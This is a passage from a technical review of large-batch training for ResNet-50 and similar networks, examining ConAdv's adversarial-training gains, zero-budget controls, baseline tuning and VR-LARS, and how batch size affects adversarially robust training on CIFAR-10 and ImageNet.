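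The accuracy gain from ConAdv doubled between batch sizes of 1K and 96K, but more than half of that increase came between 4K and 8K, where accuracy with standard training dropped by 0.3 points and accuracy with ConAdv stayed the same. From 8K to 96K, the gain grew by only 0.2 points.

ConAdv did little to stop accuracy from falling at the largest batch sizes. Between 32K and 96K, it lost 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 for standard training. ConAdv raises the usable batch size mainly because its accuracy starts higher, so it stays above the 75.9% target at larger batches. If accuracy falls in a straight line between the measured sizes, standard training drops below the target at a batch of about 49K and ConAdv at about 75K. At 96K, ConAdv alone misses the target, with 75.3%, and only the combination with AutoAugment passes it, with 76.2%.

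AutoAugment on its own became less useful as the batch grew. In further runs it lowered accuracy, from 73.2% to 72.9% at 128K and from 64.7% to 62.5% at 256K. Liu and colleagues suggest that more varied images take longer to learn from, which matters more when there are few updates. That fits with Look-LayerSAM's result at 64K, where augmentation still added 3.6 points to a vision transformer trained for 300 epochs instead of 90.

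Adding AutoAugment to ConAdv raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.1 points at every batch size, including 96K, where it added nothing to standard training. This doesn't fit the suggestion that AutoAugment's images were too hard to learn from in about 1,170 updates, because adversarial versions of the same images should have been harder still.

All of these results come from one network and one data set. Liu and colleagues also claimed success with EfficientNet in an early abstract, which is still on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They dropped the claim from the paper they published at the conference in 2022, which has results only for ResNet-50.

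The paper also does not report robust accuracy, which is probably very low if the finished network uses only its clean normalization layers, as in AdvProp.

### Gains with a budget of zero

Liu and colleagues repeated the three largest batch sizes with budgets from 0 to 12, presumably on the 255 scale. With a budget of zero, the attack cannot change the image, so these runs show what the rest of the ConAdv setup contributes. The averages below cover all eleven non-zero budgets:

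| Training | 32K | 64K | 96K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.6% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| ConAdv, budget 0 | 76.8% | 75.7% | 74.6% |
| ConAdv, average over budgets 1 to 12 | 77.3% | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| ConAdv, best budget | 77.4% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| AutoAugment | 76.9% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| ConAdv with AutoAugment, budget 0 | 77.8% | 76.8% | 75.8% |
| ConAdv with AutoAugment, average over budgets 1 to 12 | 78.1% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
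| ConAdv with AutoAugment, best budget | 78.3% | 77.4% | 76.2% |

Without AutoAugment, the zero-budget runs beat standard training by 0.2 to 0.4 points. With the best budget at each batch size, the perturbation adds a further 0.6 points at 32K, 1.0 at 64K and 0.7 at 96K.

Taking the best of eleven results favours lucky runs, especially because Liu and colleagues chose the budgets on the same images they used to report accuracy. The averages give gains of about 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 points at the three batch sizes. Every non-zero budget beat the zero-budget run at each size, so the perturbation probably improves accuracy by about half a point, but the improvement is no larger at 96K than at 32K.

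The perturbation contributed even less with AutoAugment. At a batch size of 96K, combining AutoAugment with adversarial training gave 76.2% accuracy, 1.9 points above AutoAugment alone, but 1.5 of those points remained when the perturbation budget was set to zero. The zero-budget run reached 75.8%, 0.1 points short of the MLPerf target. This also resolves the puzzle about the combined runs, since most of the apparent interaction between AutoAugment and adversarial images did not depend on the perturbation.

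The source of the zero-budget gains is unclear. If the network had processed two identical copies of each image in the same way, both halves of the loss would have had the same gradient, and the result would have matched standard training. The two copies may have received different random alterations, so that each update used two versions of every image. AutoAugment's alterations are much stronger than ordinary cropping and flipping, which would explain why the gain was larger with it. Better tuning of the ConAdv runs would produce a similar pattern. The paper lists one learning rate for each of these batch sizes and does not state whether the standard runs used the same one.

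The two sets of results also disagree in places. ConAdv's accuracy at 64K is 76.2% in the main comparison but 76.7% at the best budget here. That 0.5-point difference is as large as the whole increase in ConAdv's gain between 1K and 96K. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars that would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

They conclude that larger batches need stronger attacks, and write that the best attack budget rose from 3 at a batch size of 32K to 7 at 96K. In their results, budgets of 4 and 8 tied for best at 96K, and 7 was slightly worse. They also write that the best budget rose from 8 at 16K to 12 at 64K, but their results include no runs at 16K, and the best budget at 64K was 5 without AutoAugment and 7 with it. The best budget does tend to be higher at 96K than at 32K, but the differences in accuracy are mostly 0.1 or 0.2 points. A budget of 1 gave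 most of the gain at 32K and 96K, and half of it at 64K.

Random noise would have been a useful comparison. A reviewer for NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, had asked whether the noise in the first Berkeley paper had to be adversarial, since random noise might also work. Random perturbations need no extra gradient computation, so if they worked as well, training would not have the wait that ConAdv is meant to remove. Random noise did at least as well as adversarial perturbations in the NEFTune experiments on chat, but much worse in the pyramid experiments on vision transformers.

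### A stronger baseline at 64K

The gain from ConAdv also depends on how well the standard runs were tuned, which can be checked against other teams' results. At a batch size of 32K, the baseline of 76.6% is close to theirs. *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (2019), which introduced LAMB, reports 76.3% for LARS and 76.4% for LAMB, and *The Limit of the Batch Size* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports 76.7%.

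The ConAdv paper's 64K baseline, a standard run that reached 75.3%, looks too low. You et al. cite a Google team's run that reached 75.9% with LARS in 90 epochs, so the MLPerf target was already within reach at 64K without adversarial images. That team trained the network in 67 seconds. Measured against the Google result, ConAdv's gain shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.3.

If standard training is harder to tune at larger batch sizes, a gain measured against an imperfectly tuned baseline will seem to grow with batch size. The Berkeley team's preliminary CIFAR-10 test had the same problem, but much more severely. Given the 0.6-point difference at 64K, the standard result at 96K could have a similar error, and no other team's result is available to check it against.

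### Training accuracy falls too

Liu and colleagues motivate ConAdv with the claim that large batches lead to sharp minima and adversarial training to flatter ones. They did not measure sharpness. They did report accuracy on the training images, which helps to distinguish sharp minima from a shortage of updates:

| | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of updates | 7,040 | 3,520 | 1,760 | 1,170 |
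| Standard, training accuracy | 81.4% | 82.5% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Standard, test accuracy | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| *Gap* | 4.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| ConAdv, training accuracy | 80.3% | 80.8% | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| ConAdv, test accuracy | 77.4% | 77.3% | 76.2% | 75.3% |
| *Gap* | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

According to the sharp-minimum account, a network trained with large batches fits its training data well but does worse on new images, so the gap between training and test accuracy should widen. With standard training, the gap narrowed slightly, from 4.8 points at a batch size of 16K to 4.6 at 96K. Test accuracy fell by 2.3 points because the network fit its training data less well, with training accuracy falling by 2.5 points.

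The learning rates suggest the same explanation. The peak rate was 35 at 32K and 43 at 96K, an increase of only 23% for a batch three times as large. The 96K run had a third as many updates, so its learning rates added up to about 41% of the total at 32K. LARS moves each layer by a fraction of its size proportional to the learning rate, so the weights at 96K could travel less than half as far. Warm-up also took 41 of the 90 epochs, leaving few updates at high learning rates.

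ConAdv lowered training accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 points at every batch size and raised test accuracy, as a regularizer should. It narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by 1.9 points at both 16K and 96K, so it seems to have much the same effect at both sizes rather than correcting a defect that only large batches cause.

At still larger batch sizes, however, a shortage of updates cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy. Yang You and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with batches of 819,200 images, which allow only 141 updates in 90 epochs. Gradient descent with momentum reached 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing. Warm-up and tuning raised this to 4.6%, and LARS to 19%. If the number of updates were the only problem, much longer training should have solved it. After 1,200 epochs, or about 1,880 updates, accuracy was around 70%. Standard training with batches of 64K images does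 considerably better with slightly fewer updates.

Training beyond 3,000 epochs brought almost no improvement. The best result was 71.8%, even though 10,000 epochs give about 15,600 updates, more than four times as many as a 90-epoch run at 32K. Yang You and colleagues conclude that training longer, the remedy Hoffer and colleagues proposed, stops working for batches this large. They place the start of this regime just above 64K, which would include 96K. But their longest runs all used batches of 256K or more, so nobody has shown that extra epochs would fail at 96K.

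### Better large-batch training without adversarial images

*Accelerating Large Batch Training via Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio (GSNR)* (2023) tested a different way to improve accuracy at the same batch sizes. Its method, VR-LARS, changes the optimiser and leaves the images alone. The processors each compute a gradient for their share of the batch, and VR-LARS compares these gradients separately for every weight:

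$$r_j = \frac{g_j^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where g_j is the average gradient for weight j and σ_j² is its variance across processors. The optimiser divides each ratio by the layer's average, limits the result to between 0.1 and 1, and multiplies the gradient by it.

Suppose a layer has two weights, both with variance 0.25, and their average gradients are 1 and 0.1. Their ratios of squared average gradient to variance are 4 and 0.04, which average 2.02. After division by that average and clipping, the first weight keeps its full gradient and the second keeps a tenth of it. A weight therefore moves less when its gradient varies more across processors relative to its average.

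Here are the results at the three largest batch sizes. The VR-LARS figures are averages over five runs, and the LARS figures come from the ConAdv paper:

| Training | 32K | 64K | 96K | Gap between training and test accuracy at 96K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 76.6% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 4.6 |
| VR-LARS | 76.8% | 75.9% | 74.8% | 1.5 |
| ConAdv | 77.3% | 76.2% | 75.3% | 2.7 |
| ConAdv with AutoAugment | 78.3% | 77.3% | 76.2% | 2.2 |

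At batch sizes of 64K and 96K, VR-LARS achieved more than half of ConAdv's gain without adversarially perturbing images or training on extra ones. Below 32K, the two methods were about equal, with both reaching 77.4% accuracy at 8K. VR-LARS does not target sharpness or a lack of robustness, so its results are further evidence that the standard runs could have been improved in ordinary ways.

VR-LARS also had the smallest gap between training and test accuracy at a batch size of 96,000, but not the highest test accuracy. Its training accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 78.0% for ConAdv. A method can narrow the gap by fitting the training images less well, so ConAdv's narrower gap does not by itself show that its network is better.

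The 2023 paper suggests combining VR-LARS with ConAdv but does not test the combination. It also copies the LARS results instead of rerunning the experiments, so it doesn't independently check ConAdv's baseline. Nobody appears to have published a replication of ConAdv itself.

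## Batch size when robustness is the goal

Liu and colleagues used batches of up to 96,000 images to train a network for accuracy on ordinary photographs. Researchers who want a network that withstands attacks have usually used much smaller batches. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings of 21 earlier methods for CIFAR-10. Eleven used batches of 128 images, and the others used between 32 and 256. A few teams have varied the batch size while keeping the rest of adversarial training the same. Most of the effects they found are small, and they depend on the learning rate and the amount of training data.

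### ImageNet with batches of 512 to 8,192

Xie and Yuille repeated their pure adversarial training of ResNet-152 at five batch sizes. Every run lasted 110 epochs, so larger batches meant fewer updates:

| Batch size | Approximate updates | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 275,000 | 62.6% | 52.4% | 42.0% |
| 1,024 | 138,000 | 63.1% | 53.3% | 43.1% |
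| 2,048 | 69,000 | 62.7% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| 4,096 | 34,000 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| 8,192 | 17,000 | 61.8% | 52.1% | 41.9% |

Clean accuracy was highest at a batch size of 1,024, and accuracy under the 2,000-step attack was highest at 2,048. Sampling error makes neighbouring sizes hard to tell apart, but the 1.3-point drop in clean accuracy between 1,024 and 8,192 is probably real. Xie and Yuille do not state whether they changed the learning rate with the batch size, so poor tuning at the extremes could account for some of the drop.

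Other choices affected accuracy more than batch size did. At a batch size of 4,096, training with 5 attack steps instead of 30 raised clean accuracy from 62.1% to 66.9% but lowered robust accuracy from 42.2% to 37.8%. A much deeper network, with 638 layers, raised clean accuracy to 67.2% and robust accuracy to 46.7%.

The experiment did not include standard training at the same five batch sizes, so it cannot show directly whether adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more with large batches. Goyal and colleagues found that standard training of ResNet-50 lost only about 0.1 points of accuracy between batch sizes of 256 and 8,192. If ResNet-152 behaves similarly, pure adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about a point more at 8,192 than at 1,024. In the ConAdv experiments, which used a mixed loss, the benefit of adversarial images grew slightly over the same range.

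### CIFAR-10 and the learning rate

Pang and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images with pure adversarial training and a budget of 8. They tried each batch size with a learning rate of 0.1, and again with a rate scaled in proportion to the batch. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 10-step PGD:

| Batch size | Learning rate | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
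| 64 | 0.1 | 80.1% / 51.3% | 84.2% / 54.7% |
| 64 | 0.05 (scaled) | 82.4% / 52.5% | 85.4% / 54.9% |
| 128 | 0.1 | 82.5% / 53.6% | 86.1% / 56.6% |
| 256 | 0.1 | 83.3% / 52.2% | 86.2% / 52.9% |
| 256 | 0.2 (scaled) | 82.2% / 52.5% | 85.9% / 56.1% |
| 512 | 0.1 | 83.4% / 50.7% | 86.3% / 50.2% |
| 512 | 0.4 (scaled) | 82.2% / 53.4% | 86.5% / 55.5% |

A batch size of 128 gave the highest robust accuracy in both networks. With the learning rate fixed, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the wide network's robust accuracy by 6.4 points and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged. Scaling the learning rate reduced that drop to 1.1 points. Kamath and colleagues had found similar results for networks trained on unaltered images.

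Weight decay may explain why the fixed rate did so much damage. Each update shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting, here 0.0005. A batch of 512 gives a quarter as many updates as a batch of 128, so at the same learning rate the weights shrink a quarter as much in total. Cutting weight decay to 0.000125 at batch size 128 would reduce the total shrinkage by the same amount. Pang and colleagues tested 0.0001 at batch size 128, and the wide network scored 85.9% clean and 49.5% under PGD, close to the 86.3% and 50.2% in the table. They do not make this connection themselves. The larger batch also makes each update less noisy, which could also have contributed.

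### Extra images, real and generated

Two later teams tested batch size on CIFAR-10 with more data. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) compared batch sizes with and without 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, which a standard network had labelled, as in robust self-training. They used a learning rate of 0.1 for batches of 128 and 256, then raised it in proportion to batch size, to 0.2 at 512 and 0.4 at 1,024.

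In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used generated images instead. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Theirs had learned only from CIFAR-10's training images, and it generated pictures of a requested class, so each came with a label. Adding generated images did not make an epoch longer, because it still consisted of 50,000 images, of which 20% or 30% were originals.

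In runs with a batch size of 512, adding a million generated images raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 91.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.4% to 63.4%. Going from one million to 50 million added only 0.1 and 1.2 points, respectively. When the diffusion model took 5 steps per image instead of 20, its images resembled those in CIFAR-10 less closely, and with a million of them clean accuracy fell to 88.9% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 57.8%.

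For their batch-size comparison, Wang and colleagues used 5 million generated images, the TRADES loss and an initial learning rate of 0.2 at every size. Both teams trained a WideResNet-28-10 against a budget of 8. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under strong attacks:

| Batch size | Gowal and colleagues, no extra images | Gowal and colleagues, 500,000 extra | Wang and colleagues, 5 million generated |
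|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 84.9% / 50.8% | 90.1% / 56.7% | 91.1% / 63.9% |
| 256 | 83.4% / 50.7% | 90.7% / 57.6% | 91.2% / 64.7% |
| 512 | 83.3% / 51.7% | 91.0% / 57.8% | 91.8% / 65.2% |
| 1,024 | 83.5% / 50.6% | 90.9% / 58.4% | 91.9% / 65.3% |
| 2,048 | not tested | not tested | 92.0% / 65.5% |

Without extra images, training with a batch size of 512 gave robust accuracy 0.88 points higher than training with 128. Gowal and colleagues trained their default network ten times and found a standard deviation of 0.23 points in robust accuracy, so the gain is larger than ordinary variation. However, 512 was the best of three alternatives, so the measured gain is somewhat inflated. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so its apparent drop at the larger batch sizes could easily be chance.

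With the extra images, robust accuracy rose at every step, by 1.7 points in all. Clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points up to a batch of 512 and then levelled off.

Wang and colleagues' network improved when they increased the batch size and kept the learning rate fixed, but in Pang and colleagues' experiments a fixed rate badly hurt robustness. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Networks trained only on the original 50,000 images suffer from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in training while it keeps rising on the training images. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs without generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 54.4% and ended at 45.3%. With 5 million generated images, it did not fall. A larger batch at a fixed rate reduces noise and weight decay, which normally limit overfitting but are not needed when there is plenty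 of data. This explanation remains a guess because the two teams also used different losses and learning-rate schedules.

A batch of 2,048 beats 512 by only 0.2 points clean and 0.3 robust, and other runs in the same paper cast doubt on that advantage. Another network trained with 5 million generated images and a batch of 512 scored 91.2% clean and 64.1% robust, well below the 91.8% and 65.2% in the table. With 20 million generated images and 400 epochs, a batch of 2,048 reached 63.7% under AutoAttack and a batch of 512 reached 64.3%. The share of original images differed in the second comparison and may have differed in the first.

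Longer training made a clearer difference. At a batch size of 2,048, 400 epochs allow only about 9,800 updates. Extending the run to 2,400 epochs raised clean accuracy from 91.3% to 92.6% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.7% to 67.3%. Wang and colleagues also considered hardware limits when choosing the batch size, using 2,048 for this network and 1,024 for a larger one that needed more memory per image.

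### Hundreds of millions of images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, went further with generated CIFAR-10 images. After a preliminary search, they used batches of 1,024 for up to 10 million images and 2,048 for more. They lowered the learning rate as the data grew, from 0.3 for up to 10 million images to 0.2 for up to 200 million and 0.1 for 300 million. They chose these settings by robust accuracy and published no clean accuracies for the search.

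Bartoldson and colleagues cut the learning rate by a third when they doubled the batch size, whereas the linear scaling rule would have doubled the rate. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, which governs the noise in training, therefore fell to a third of its earlier value, and to a sixth at 300 million images. This fits the idea that noisy updates are most useful when data are scarce.

Their main aim was a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data. For generated images of perfect quality, the formula is

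$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48,$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and L the TRADES loss on attacked test images. Multiplying the number of images by 20 halves the second term. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, the best use of extra computation is to enlarge the network and the data set at about the same rate. Batch size does not appear in the formula. Guided by it, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 500 million images, some of them repeats, and reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues' best network had 93.3% and 70.7%.

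The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the network and data set. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had hidden the object or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. If people would correctly classify every image the network got right, their average accuracy would be about 90.5%. This is a rough estimate because there were so few judges, but it counts against the assumption that a budget of 8 never changes the right answer on CIFAR-10. Some of the robustness these networks lack may be impossible to achieve under the usual test.

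### How the batch changes the attack

In adversarial training, the batch can affect the altered images as well as the weight updates, for example through batch normalization. If PGD runs the network in training mode, batch normalization uses the current batch's means and variances, so the images affect one another's outputs. The attack also targets a slightly different network from the finished one, which uses running averages. The images affect one another more when fewer are normalized together, since each image contributes 1/4 of the mean in a group of 4 and 1/512 in a group of 512.

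Pang and colleagues instead used the running averages while creating the adversarial images. Clean accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.9 points in all six networks they tried, and accuracy under AutoAttack changed by less than 0.4 points either way. Removing the batch's influence on the attack improved clean accuracy about as much as any change of batch size in these studies. They suggest that clean accuracy also rose because, in training mode, every intermediate PGD step feeds into the running averages, so the trained network's statistics partly reflect images from unfinished attacks.

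Xie and Yuille found a related mismatch on ImageNet, where the variance within a batch still differed from the running average for some features at the end of adversarial training. When they used the running averages for the last 10 epochs of training, accuracy under the 2,000-step attack rose from 39.2% to 42.2%, and clean accuracy stayed about the same, at 62.1% instead of 62.3%. All five runs in their batch-size comparison included this step, which may have reduced the differences between sizes.

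Batch normalization often computes its statistics from one processor's share of the batch rather than the whole batch. Gowal and colleagues split every batch over 32 processor cores, which leaves 4 images per core at a batch size of 128 and 32 at 1,024. They do not say whether each core computed its own statistics. If so, noisy statistics could explain some of the disadvantage of their smaller batches.

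Batch size can also affect the attack through rounding. Software usually averages the loss over a batch, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. With exact arithmetic, this would make no difference to FGSM or PGD, because both use only the gradient's direction. But computers round very small numbers to zero. The smallest positive number in a common 16-bit format is about 0.00000006. A gradient of 0.000002 is large enough to store, but after division by 128 it rounds to zero, and FGSM leaves that pixel unchanged.

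Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect on four standard ImageNet networks. Their attacks became weaker as they increased the batch from 1 image to 128. The largest drop in success rate was from 94.5% to 85.5%, for PGD with an l2 budget against Inception v3. The effect was smaller when the budget capped the change to each pixel, as in the batch-size comparisons above. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the problem.

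Redgrave and Crum attribute the weakening of the attacks to vanishing gradients, and the attacks were indeed weaker with 16-bit numbers. Rounding explains the drop with 32-bit numbers less convincingly, because they can get much smaller before they reach zero, and dividing a binary number by 128 loses no precision until then. Many attack programs add a tiny constant to the gradient's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. When the gradient is itself tiny, this constant shortens the attack's step, which would explain why l2 attacks weakened most. Redgrave and Crum did not test this.

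They also didn't train any networks on the weakened images, so it is unclear whether the effect makes adversarial training worse. They warn that summing the loss during training would require new learning rates and other settings, but this applies only if the same loss updates the weights. PGD computes its gradients separately, so a program can sum the loss for the attack and average it for the update. Testing is the more immediate concern, because a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

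### Does the best batch size grow with the data?

Robust accuracy peaked at larger batch sizes in the studies with more training images:

| Study | Training images | Batch sizes tested | Best for clean accuracy | Best for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, WideResNet, scaled rate | 50,000 | 64–512 | 512 | 128 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 50,000 | 128–1,024 | 128 | 512 |
| Gowal and colleagues, extra images | 550,000 | 128–1,024 | 512 | 1,024 |
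| Xie and Yuille | 1.28 million | 512–8,192 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Wang and colleagues | about 5 million | 128–2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Bartoldson and colleagues' batch sizes, 1,024 and then 2,048, fit the same pattern, although they used 1,024 for amounts of data at which Wang and colleagues preferred 2,048. In two rows, the best batch size for robustness is also the largest one tested, so the true optimum could be higher.

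The amount of data may not be what allows larger batches, because runs with more data also tend to be longer. Gowal and colleagues trained for 200 epochs without the extra images and 400 with them. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the network nearly every image once, so ten times the data meant ten times the training. A longer run can use larger batches and still have enough updates. Separating the two explanations would require varying the batch size and the amount of data while keeping the total number of images shown, counting repeats, fixed.

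Clean accuracy does not reliably follow this pattern. When the learning rate suited the batch size, clean accuracy varied by about 1.5 points at most, and some of that was noise. Pure adversarial training on ImageNet lowered the clean accuracy of Xie and Yuille's network by about 16 points at every batch size, from 78.9% with standard training.

A batch size of 96,000 is 12 times the largest Xie and Yuille tested and 48 times the largest in the CIFAR-10 comparisons. At that size, 110 epochs of ImageNet would allow about 1,400 updates, compared with 17,000 at 8,192, where both clean and robust accuracy were already falling. Between 2,048 and 8,192, each doubling of the batch lowered clean accuracy by about half a point and robust accuracy by 0.7 points. If that rate continued up to 96,000, clean accuracy would fall a further 1.6 points and robust accuracy a further 2.5. The real losses could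 well be larger, since most of the drop in the ConAdv experiments came at batch sizes above 32,000.
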